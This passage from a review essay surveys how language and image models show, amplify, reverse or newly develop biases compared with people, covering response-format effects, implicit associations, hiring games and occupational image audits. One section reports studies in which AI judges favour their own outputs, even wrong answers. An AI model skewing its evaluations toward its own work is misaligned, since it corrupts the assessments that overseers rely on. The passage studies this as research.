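With reasoning switched off and "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91. Huang then reversed the printed order and attributed −0.70 of the score to the word and −0.21 to the position. The −0.70 could have come from the word "no" or from a tendency to reject, so Huang replaced the words with the letters A and B and varied which letter meant approval. Sonnet's remaining bias was +0.04, indistinguishable from zero, so it had no general tendency to reject what the question proposed.

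GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. Without reasoning, it looked almost unbiased on the ordinary comparison, scoring −0.08. But with neutral letters as labels, it had a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question put forward, and this bias also appeared with other labels. An opposite reaction to the words themselves presumably hid the bias in the ordinary comparison. Reasoning brought Sonnet's score about 0.70 closer to zero and roughly halved Luna's bias towards affirming, but it barely changed Luna's ordinary score.

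Huang recruited no new human participants, so the experiment can't show how these pulls compare with people's. Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with statements put to them, which is called acquiescence. Luna's pull resembles acquiescence, while Sonnet's is in the opposite direction. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for acquiescence in slightly older models and found that they leaned towards answering "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, changing a neutral A/B question into a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

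Some of this bias disappears when a model can answer freely instead of choosing yes or no. Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had a separate model classify the replies. The models chose a course of action 97.5% of the time, and across dilemmas their decisions correlated at about 0.87 with ratings they had given on numerical scales. The models therefore had fairly stable positions on the dilemmas, but the yes-or-no format distorted their answers.

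### A stronger bias or a firmer answer

A larger effect in a model does not always mean that the model is more easily swayed. Huang describes the answers with a formula that separates susceptibility from decisiveness:

p± = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s))

In this formula, θ is how strongly the respondent favours a course, m is how far the wording pushes the respondent, and s is how gradually answers change as θ changes. When s is small, answers are firm and jump from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over a small change in θ. The table shows the gap in answers between two wordings for two respondents with the same m (0.2).

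| | Firm answers (s = 0.1) | Gradual answers (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly balanced dilemma (θ = 0) | 76 points | 20 points |
| Clear-cut dilemma (θ = 0.8) | 0.2 points | 11 points |

The firm respondent seems nearly four times as biased on the balanced dilemma but immune on the clear-cut one. Whether a model appears more or less biased than people can therefore depend on which dilemmas the experimenter picks.

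The average answer of 285 people changes gradually even if each person is firm, because their tipping points differ. A model's answers come from a single set of probabilities, which post-training has often made more concentrated. This difference could explain some of the amplification that Cheung and colleagues found, but it can't explain a bias that people don't have at all.

The same doubt applies to the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 with people. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to be more uncompromising. If 80% of people would always save the larger group and 20% never would, a model that always saves it would be more extreme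 than the average across people, even though it would choose as most of them do.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* extended the test to 52 models. Commercial models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters were fairly close to human judgements, but updating a model did not reliably bring it closer. In medicine, Petrova (2025) reports on a study in which cognitive biases were often larger in models than in practising doctors (*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*). Doctors are a better baseline for that task than the general public, but the size of the gap still depends on how firmly the doctors and the models answer.

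### Changes that people ignore

If a model changes its answers whenever anything in the prompt changes, a shift in the human direction may be a coincidence. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested for this with 2,578 pairs of survey questions. In some pairs, the second version included a change known to affect people's answers. To test acquiescence, for example, they turned a choice between "more united" and "more divided" into a question that began "Wouldn't you agree". Other changes swapped "allow" for "forbid", reversed the order of the options, and added or removed a middle option or a "don't know". In the control pairs, they added typing errors or scrambled the letters inside words, which doesn't change people's answers.

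Nine models, all versions of Llama 2 or GPT-3.5, answered each question 50 times. No model followed the human pattern on all five biases, and every model reacted to the misspellings. Even the most human-like model, the base version of Llama 2 70B, reacted to them on three of the five kinds of question. GPT-3.5 Turbo shifted slightly towards agreement when the wording invited it. This would have looked like human acquiescence without the misspelling control, in which scrambled letters moved the model's answers about four times as far.

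Preference training made the models less like people. The chat versions of Llama 2 reacted less than the base versions to most of the changes that sway people, and more to misspellings. In the 29 comparisons where misspellings affected both versions, the effect was larger in the chat version 23 times, and 81% larger on average. A model's success in matching the public's opinions did not indicate whether it would react to wording as the public does.

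Tjuatja and colleagues took the human pattern from earlier studies instead of giving the new questions to people. Their experiment can therefore show that a model's answers shifted in the wrong direction, but not that they shifted too far. Newer tests of different models support the broad conclusion. The models Rupprecht and colleagues tested favoured the last option, not the first, and those Braun tested leaned towards "no" where people lean towards "yes".

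### Stated and revealed attitudes

Experiments on social prejudice often measure a gap between what people say about a group and how they treat it. Bai and colleagues adapted this idea to language models in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). Their word association test gives a model a list of words and asks it to label each one with one of two targets, such as a man's name and a woman's name. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scoring:

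score = share of group 1 words given the stereotyped target + share of group 2 words given the stereotyped target − 1

A model that assigns "Ben" to seven of eight career words and "Julia" to six of eight family words scores 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625. Random labels score 0 on average. Labelling every word "Ben" also scores 0, so a preference for one name doesn't count as a stereotype.

Models that showed little bias when asked about groups directly had systematic biases on this test. But the human test that inspired it measures how quickly people respond, while this one measures what the model chooses. A person asked to divide "salary" and "wedding" between Ben and Julia might also follow the stereotype, because the request offers no other basis for an answer. A score of 0.625 therefore shows an association, but not that it is stronger than people's. The score also depends on whether the model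 reasons before answering, which reduced the bias by up to 91% in some settings.

Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used dialect to test models' attitudes toward African Americans without naming the group. As Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the experiments, models received the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. Several widely used models were more likely to give the speaker of African American English a lower-status job, a conviction or a death sentence. When asked directly, the same models described African Americans in positive terms. Training on human preferences reduced the open prejudice but apparently not the hidden kind.

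Because the texts have the same content, the difference must come from the model's response to the dialect. The comparison with people is less secure. Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that the stereotypes behind the models' judgements were more negative than any that people now willingly express, but this sets a covert measure of models against an overt measure of people, who also hide prejudice or fail to notice it. To find out whether the models amplify this prejudice, researchers would have to give people the same texts and ask them to choose the jobs and criminal sentences.

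### Response times and reasoning tokens

In the Implicit Association Test, the timed sorting task that Caliskan and colleagues adapted for word embeddings, people usually take longer when a pairing, such as Black people with good words, goes against a common association. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) argues that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have a counterpart to this delay. They take more steps on harder problems, much as people take more time.

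In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025), since accepted by *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Lee and Lai gave reasoning models a version of the sorting task and counted their reasoning tokens. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 used more tokens for pairings that went against common associations, just as people take longer on them. On the race and gender tests, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens for the stereotyped pairings. Lee and Lai think its safety training is the likely reason.

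Token counts can't be converted to milliseconds, so the experiment can compare the direction of the human and model effects but not their size. Extra tokens can also have different causes. A model might find an unfamiliar pairing harder to follow, or it might follow the pairing easily but use more tokens to consider whether it should associate a race with bad words at all. Researchers could distinguish these causes only by reading the model's reasoning.

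Psychologists also disagree about the human test. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption*, reports an analysis of 109,000 sessions on 39 topics, which suggests that people's scores reflect their effort to avoid mistakes more than automatic prejudice. If so, o3-mini might match the human pattern without sharing the process behind it, and similar caution could slow people's responses to one pairing and lengthen Claude's reasoning about the other.

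*Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, the largest comparison with human data, used another measure. Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues compared the response times of 802,070 people in the United States and Britain, on a test that pairs men's and women's names with career and family, with the distances between the same words inside 25 language models, 12 of them large ones. They reasoned that if a model places "Ben" near "career", people should respond quickly when the two share a category.

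The strongest correlation, 0.66 in absolute value, came from Llama 2 7B. Greater distances generally went with slower responses in the simpler models that learn by predicting nearby words, as expected, but consistently went with faster responses in the large models. Preference training can't be the main reason, because GloVe, an older set of word embeddings made without it, had the same reversal.

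Porshnev and colleagues suggest that large models treat personal names differently from other words. They report that names have smaller distances in these models and that people respond to them faster. That pattern alone would make distance and response time rise together, so it doesn't explain the reversal. But it shows that a model can predict response times from the kind of word without capturing any gender bias. The large human sample makes the average time for each pair of words very precise, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the correlation still rests on the small vocabulary of a single test.

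The two measures therefore appear to capture different things. A high correlation shows that the model contains information related to people's speed on these words, but not that the model would favour a man for promotion, or by how much.

### Reversed biases

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pattern is one of several that run against a familiar human bias. Fulgu and Capraro (2024) found others in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Andreas Maier's *When Inclusion Turns Upside-Down* (2026) reports that the latest models consistently attributed short phrases with masculine associations to female writers. The models also judged violence against women as far less acceptable than comparable violence against men. Porshnev and colleagues cite an example in which ChatGPT accepted a woman using violence against a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but not a man using violence against a woman for the same purpose.

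These results depart from equal treatment, but showing whether they also depart from human judgement requires people's answers to the same questions. People may also judge violence against women more harshly, in which case the models might have amplified a human bias instead of reversing one. The attributed phrases are more likely to show a reversal, since the usual stereotype is that a child who writes about playing football is a boy. Confirming this would still require asking people to guess who wrote the same phrases.

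Fulgu and Capraro suspected that training for inclusiveness had gone too far. This is plausible, but a gap between finished models and a stereotype isn't enough to confirm it. Comparing the same model before and after that training, as Cheung and colleagues did with Llama, could confirm it.

### Shared behaviour without a shared cause

Even when a model's answers closely match people's, the cause may be different. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models learn to reproduce the most frequent patterns of word use in their training data. A person may avoid acting because they would feel guilty about the harm, while a model may recommend inaction because advice columns often do. As the paper's title states, a model that shows less bias does not necessarily make better decisions. For example,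 a model that answered every dilemma by tossing a coin would show no effect of wording, but its advice would be useless.

One way to look for a common cause is to check whether a bias grows and shrinks under the same conditions in people and models. Rewording a question sways people more when they are unsure of their opinions. Tjuatja and colleagues found that models from 2023 were no more likely to react to rewording when their original answers were uncertain. Huang did find this pattern in newer models, where wording mattered most on dilemmas that the model rated as close calls.

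This resemblance is still weak evidence of human-like psychology. Any system that has a fixed bias toward one of two answers and must choose between them will behave the same way, because the bias changes the choice only when the two answers are otherwise nearly balanced.

The models were probably also trained on descriptions of the experiments, since web text covers many classic studies, often giving both the typical human error and the correct answer. A model trained on these descriptions could repeat the error and appear to share the human bias, or give the correct answer and appear not to have it. Nineteen of Huang's 20 dilemmas kept their published wording, and Huang accepts that they may have been in the models' training data. The Reddit dilemmas that Cheung and colleagues adapted carry a similar risk, because the training data may include the original posts along with other users'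 verdicts.

Comparing two wordings of the same story reduces the problem of contamination, since the model has had the same exposure to the story in both cases. Remembering users' verdict should also make the model's advice more consistent. If it had learned that users thought the roommate deserved help, it should answer "yes" to leaving the meeting and "no" to staying, instead of "no" to both. Contamination is therefore a poor explanation for the tendency to answer "no", although it could account for some of the biases that models share with people.

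## Tests for preferences with no apparent source in human data

People have written for centuries about most of the subjects of psychology experiments, so it is hard to show that a model's bias about them is new. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing categories that the training text hardly covers. For example, nobody had an opinion about a people called the Tufa before psychologists invented them, and few writers compared human prose with chatbot prose before chatbots were common. If a model shows a preference within such a category, it can't simply have copied that preference from text about the category.

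A model that prefers a category nobody had written about may still have copied a more general preference from human data. Suppose a model prefers product descriptions by other models because they contain no spelling mistakes. It could have learned that careful spelling is a good sign even if nobody had written about AI descriptions. These tests therefore rule out existing opinions about the category as a source, but the model may still be applying a more general preference to a new case.

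### Text by people and text by models

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models making recommendations favour items described by a model. The team collected human descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) then wrote their own versions. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the writing model received only that list and the title. For papers, the model received everything except the abstract, along with a target length because its abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long as the originals. For films, it received only the title and year.

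The same five models then made the choices. Each prompt presented a human-written and a model-written description of the same item as if they were rival offers, without saying who wrote them, and asked the model to recommend one. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always took the first offer would pick each kind of description half the time. Favoring the first offer could therefore hide a preference for human or model writing, but it could not create the appearance of one.

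The model descriptions might simply have been better, so as a check, 13 research assistants made the same choices without knowing who had written each description. Six of them judged each kind of item. The model descriptions they saw were all by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and they could also say that they had no preference.

| Items | Model that wrote the text | People who chose the model's version | Models that chose it |
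|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The size and even the type of bias depend on the item. For products, the models and the people had opposite preferences, so the models' bias was not one these people shared. For papers and films described by GPT-4, both groups preferred GPT-4's version, but the models did so more strongly, so the bias was amplified. For films described by GPT-3.5, people and models hardly differed.

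The human baseline is the weakest part of the experiment. Six assistants can't represent shoppers, let alone the people who wrote the training data, and Laurito and colleagues call this part preliminary. The film descriptions may also have differed in content, because the models had to write them from memory. But the gap of 53 percentage points for GPT-4's product descriptions is too large to dismiss easily.

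Because the same models wrote and chose, the data can also show whether each model preferred its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, fitted the choices with this formula:

share choosing the model's text = average + writer effect + chooser effect + own-model premium

The writer effect measures how much all models favor a given writer's text, and the chooser effect measures how much a given chooser favors model text in general. The premium applies only when the writer and chooser are the same model. For products, models chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

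There could therefore be a small premium that the data don't show, but the main effect is a preference the models share. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and declares an interest in the question, but anyone can check the public data used in the calculation.

### A model's preference for its own output

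Other experiments did find that models favour their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 pairs of summaries of the same news article, one written by the model being tested and the other by another model or a person. One test asked the model which summary was better, and another asked which one it had written. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the model's probabilities.

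GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and all three models did better than chance. They also tended to prefer their own summaries. Quality can't fully explain this, because when two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, the rates at which they preferred their own added up to more than 100%. Only one summary in each pair can be better, so two accurate judges' rates would add up to exactly 100%, such as 60% and 40%.

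To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both models were more than 90% accurate. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, including on a second news collection not used in training. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, showed the same relationship. The researchers also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. In one news collection, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary that carried their own label. The swap made no clear difference in the other collection or for Llama 2.

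Panickssery and colleagues present this as evidence for a causal link, not proof, and acknowledge that they did not control for the true quality of the summaries. The models were also trained to identify their own summary by answering "1" or "2", then used the same format to state their preferences within similar pairs. They may have carried over the trained answer, in which case the experiment would exaggerate how much recognition matters in ordinary use.

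Later researchers controlled for quality by using questions with checkable answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that stronger models favour their own answers more, but much of this preference is justified because those answers are right. Harmful self-preference, in which a judge favours its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge handled badly.

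Even that may have little to do with the self. A judge that can't solve a problem may have to guess which answer is right, so it will pick its own wrong answer about half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured

excess = chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing the other model's wrong answer

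On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of winning, only 0.3 points above the control. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance, 19.3 points above the control, so part of its preference was real. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The researchers also repeated the news summary test and looked at cases where a separate judge, GPT-5, had rated the model's own summary worse than the other. In those cases, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own summary than an equally inferior one by another model.

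Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and then all ten rated the resulting sets. The models' choices were still distinguishable, since a simple program could tell which model had made a set 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. Self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks.

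Calling a set "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" still raised its ratings by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. This bias could easily be inherited from human data, since people are often partial to their own work, but Chae and colleagues did not test people.

Self-preference returns in tests with full answers and newer models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. For every answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven, which controls for the answer's quality. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average.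 Telling the models who had written each answer slightly weakened the effect.

Models could produce this result without recognising their own answers. If a model has learned that good medical answers are long and cautious, it will write such answers and rank them highly. Researchers could test this by having other models imitate the judge's style. If the judge ranked the imitations as highly as its own answers, its preference would be for the style rather than the author. The story experiment counts somewhat against this explanation, because each model's choice of ingredients also reflected its own standards of quality.

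### Hiring from invented groups

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave models a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city whose residents belong to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one job becomes vacant and one person from each group applies. The player picks an applicant, learns whether the hire succeeded and earns a point if it did. The 20 jobs fall into four classes, based on whether people associate them with warmth and competence. Doctors, for example, rank high on both and janitors low on both.

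The player doesn't know that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job. Any pattern in who gets which job therefore comes from the player's expectations or from chance.

The following invented sequence shows how a lasting bias can arise. The manager always picks the group with the best success rate so far in that kind of job, assumes a 50% success rate for any untried group, and breaks ties at random.

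| Round | Job | Group hired | Result | Group's record in that kind of job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor | Tufa | Failure | 0% |
| 2 | Janitor | Tufa | Success | 100% |
| 3 | Doctor | Aima | Success | 100% |
| 4 | Janitor | Tufa | Success | 100% |
| 5 | Doctor | Aima | Success | 100% |
| 6 | Doctor | Aima | Failure | 67% |

The manager now hires Aimas as doctors and Tufas as janitors. A Tufa doctor had only a one in ten chance of failing, but the manager won't find this out without hiring another one. When an Aima later fails, the manager keeps hiring Aimas, because 67% for them is still higher than the 50% assumed for the Reku and Weki. The manager can't notice the problem from the score either, since any way of choosing earns 36 points on average. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2021) had already proposed this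 kind of explanation for human stereotypes.

To measure the sorting, Wu and colleagues used a stratification index:

SI = 2 − average entropy of the groups' jobs, in bits

The entropy of a group's jobs is 2 if they are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 if they all fall in one class. The index therefore runs from 0 for no sorting to 2 for complete sorting. Random hiring scored 0.25, because about ten hires per group will spread unevenly by chance. The 200 people in the comparison group scored 0.84. The leading models of each family averaged 1.39, ranging from 0.89 for Qwen2.5 72B with written reasoning to 1.83 for OpenAI's o3.

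Newer and larger models generally sorted more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku. But a low score doesn't guarantee fair hiring, because the index measures sorting, not exclusion. A manager who hired a Tufa for every job would spread the Tufa evenly over the four classes and appear unbiased.

If the models were sorting groups by the sound of their names, each group should get the same jobs in every game. In most models, the pattern instead changed from game to game about as much as it did between people. When the researchers replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used stereotyped jobs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again sorted strongly, but the pattern was much more consistent from game to game, which looks like an inherited stereotype.

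The researchers also asked five models to fill single vacancies with no history, and pooled 400 answers per model and type of prompt. They concluded that the models had no prior associations because all the scores were below 0.25. But the chance level is 0.25 for 40 hires and only about 0.02 for 400. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 when it answered without reasoning, and it also repeated its patterns across games more than the other models did, so its sorting probably began partly with the names. Gemini 2.5 Flash's sorting is harder to attribute to the names, because it scored only 0.04 without a history but 1.42 in a version of the game in which it made its hires through a software tool.

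When the chance of success fell to 10%, most models tried more groups and sorted less. Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 without written reasoning, although nine in ten of its hires failed. It may have been repeating earlier choices whether or not they had worked. Raising the temperature made little difference. The most effective change was adding a variety bonus of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of people from that group already hired for that class of job. Almost every model then sorted less than random hiring would. Simply asking the models to be fair helped much less. Their sorting therefore seems to come from pursuing the stated goal too narrowly rather than from a fixed attitude to any group.

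In another version, the groups did differ, and each group's success rate was 90%, 85%, 80% or 75%, depending on the job. Afterwards the models named the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Poor exploration only partly explains this, because even a manager who tried all 16 combinations of the four groups and four job classes equally would see two or three results for each, far too few to tell 90% from 85%.

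In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found that populations of interacting models developed strong collective biases as they settled on shared conventions, even when the individual models showed none.

### Sources that these tests leave open

A general preference for predictable text could explain much of the preference for model-written descriptions. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) argues that model judges in effect equate quality with token probability. Żatuchin's review of earlier work cites one study in which judges scored predictable text higher whoever had written it, and another in which rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. Human raters may also favor typical text, in which case preference training could have amplified this bias.

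To test whether models prefer model-written text because it is more predictable, researchers could pair human and model texts that state the same facts and are equally probable under several base models. They would then ask models and a large sample of people to choose between the texts in each pair. If the models still chose the model-written text and the people did not, predictability could not be the reason.

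**AI text in the training data.** Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that the preference for model-written text comes from training data. Their doubt is more convincing for the older models in the experiment than for current ones, whose data contains much more text by AI. Researchers could test whether training data is the source by training one copy of a model on text from before chatbots were common and another on a mixture that includes recent text. Both copies would need the same post-training, with example answers written only by people. If only the second copy preferred model-written text, it would have learned the preference from other models rather than developed it independently. Human writers would still not share the preference, as in subliminal learning.

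**Settling early.** People also stop exploring too soon, and they write about their choices, so a model could have learned the habit from them, or even from research on human bias. In *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026), ChatGPT-4o and Qwen followed reports of what other people did even when that behaviour was clearly no evidence of what those people preferred. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that papers about biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies for models. Remembering the hiring study can't explain everything, because models also sorted people in a game about resettling refugees, which used different group names and replaced jobs with cities. They scored 1.13 on average.

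A controlled experiment could show whether the habit of settling early depends on human examples. Researchers would train one set of small models on game records from players who settle early and another set on records from players who keep trying every option. Both sets would then play with new groups. If the second set also settled early, the habit would come from how the models learn or choose. If it kept exploring, the habit would come from the examples.

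### When to call a bias new

Researchers first have to specify which part of a model's behavior is new. No human source contains the idea that Aimas make better doctors than Tufas, so a model that acts on it in the hiring game has a new bias. But people in the same game also sorted groups into jobs on thin evidence, so the model is amplifying an existing human tendency when it does the same.

A claim that a bias is new should then meet four conditions:

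- People who do the same task do not show the bias, or lean the other way, and there are enough of them to make the comparison reliable.
- Real differences in quality do not justify the preference.
- The preference survives changes to the order of the options, their labels and any invented names.
- Researchers have searched the training data for a source, including the post-training examples and text by other models, or have trained a model without the suspected source.

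The evidence that models prefer model-written product descriptions comes closest to meeting the first condition, but it includes only six people. The studies of self-preference account best for differences in quality, but they do not include a comparison group of people judging their own work under the same rules. The hiring game has a large human baseline and equal groups by design, but at least one model's prior associations with the names may have affected its choices.

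None of these studies meets the last condition, which matters because the lighthouse keeper called Elias also seemed to have no source until researchers could search a model's post-training data. When the data is secret, researchers can show only that the people they tested do not share the bias.

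## Studies of models in use, and of their effects on people and later models

Many audits compare a finished model's output with figures about the real world. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photos of people's faces in ten occupations, 100 for each. They sorted the pictures by gender and race using CLIP, the component that Stable Diffusion uses to represent prompts, and compared the results with American labour statistics. CLIP classed 99% of the pictured software developers as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the American workforce. It classed every pictured nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as a woman.

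One result reversed a real difference instead of exaggerating it. In the American workforce, a larger share of cooks than of chefs are white, but in the pictures, most chefs were white and most cooks were non-white. This pattern matches the prestige of the two jobs better than the racial makeup of the people who do them.

### Which reference to use

The workforce is not what the model learned from. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared Stable Diffusion with its training data, the captioned web images in LAION. They generated 500 images for each of 62 occupations and four prompts, and found training images by searching the captions for the occupation. For each occupation, they calculated

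A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training images. The average was 12.6 points, which looks like strong amplification.

But the captions differ from the prompts, because people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender for 68% of the training images of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. A prompt for "a photo of the face of a mechanic" therefore resembles the captions that leave gender out, which mostly accompany pictures of men.

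The table shows how much this matters for engineers. Women made up 10% of the engineers in the generated images. The workforce figure comes from *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), a later audit of the same family of models.

| Reference | Women among engineers | Model's 10% compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| All training images of engineers | 25% | 15 points too low |
| Training images whose captions leave out gender | 10% | No difference |
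| American workforce, 2023 | 16% | 6 points too low |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 50% | 40 points too low |

Across all the occupations, amplification fell from 12.6 to 8.7 points when Seshadri and colleagues left out captions that stated a gender. It fell to 4.4 when they also chose the captions worded most like the prompts. When they used the training captions as prompts, it was 0.7. That figure understates the amplification, because many of the captions state a gender. For captions that don't, it was 2.1.

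The model had therefore mostly learned which images go with captions that don't mention gender. A user who asks for an engineer still sees a smaller share of women than the training images of engineers contain. The cause is a form of reporting bias, since what caption writers leave out skews the model's pictures. The study excluded occupations whose majority gender differed between the training images and the output, so it could not detect reversals.

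### Newer audits

In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) asked 13 commercial image generators for people in 75 occupations.

| Stereotype of the occupation | Men in the American workforce | Men in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Neither | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes. The figures fit a simpler pattern in which the models show too many men in every category. In stereotypically female occupations, that makes the images slightly less stereotyped than the workforce. The share of men ranged from 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3, so a heavy skew isn't inevitable. Contreras works for the company that sells the testing tool.

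Language models misrepresent the workforce in other ways. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. DeepSeek and Mistral each gave every worker in the typical occupation the same gender. The four models mostly exaggerated the real majority, but they reversed it in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, and made women the majority in 20 of those. All four made most chefs women, although 23% of American chefs are women. Gemini made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in the workforce.

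The direction of a racial bias can depend on whether the output is text or images. White workers' share of the written profiles averaged 31 points below their share of the workforce. But *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial image generators with prompts such as "a person" and "someone", and about 96% of the people in the 3,200 images looked white. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image mostly produced women (93.7% of the time), while GPT Image 1.5 mostly produced men (70.6%). GPT Image 1.5's results also depended on the wording, with men in 99.2% of images of "a human being" but women in 72.5% of images of "someone". Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in its training data, but an audit of finished products can't confirm this.

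### One model instead of ten recruiters

A bias that every firm shares affects people differently from one that varies between recruiters, even when its average strength is the same. For example, a hypothetical applicant deserves a score of 70 and needs 68 to get an interview. Recruiters at six of ten firms dislike something irrelevant about her and give her 60, while those at the other four like it and give her 75. Her average score is 66, four points too low, but she still gets four interviews. If all ten firms use a model that gives her 66, she gets no interviews.

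The shared bias is sometimes better for the applicant. If she needed only 65, she would get ten interviews from the model's scores and only four from the recruiters'. But with the model, her result depends on a single judgement, so applying to more firms doesn't help. A firm also can't reduce the model's error by averaging ten of its scores, whereas averaging the ten recruiters' scores cancels part of their errors.

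Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, calculate how often applicants would get no interviews at all. If each of n firms interviews a quarter of the applicants, and the firms judge independently, an applicant's chance of getting none is

(1 − 0.25)^n

This is 5.6% with ten firms and 0.3% with twenty. If every firm uses the same ranking, it is 75% however many firms there are.

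Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions, giving each firm one of 20 models at random. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, far fewer than if all the firms had shared a single ranking but far more than if they had judged applicants independently.

Some of this agreement is justified, because some applicants suit a job better than others. Human recruiters reading the same résumés would also agree to some extent, but the simulation has no human group for comparison, so it doesn't show how much exclusion the models add. Correlated choices can also help the applicants who get offers. Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work by Peng and Garg, who argue that about as many people find work whether or not choices are correlated, and that those with several offers can choose the job they prefer.

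Agreement between models does more harm when they share a prejudice. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models from different companies choose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They varied one applicant's name to signal race and gender, and the graduation date to signal age. Each model made 121,600 decisions before post-training and the same number after it.

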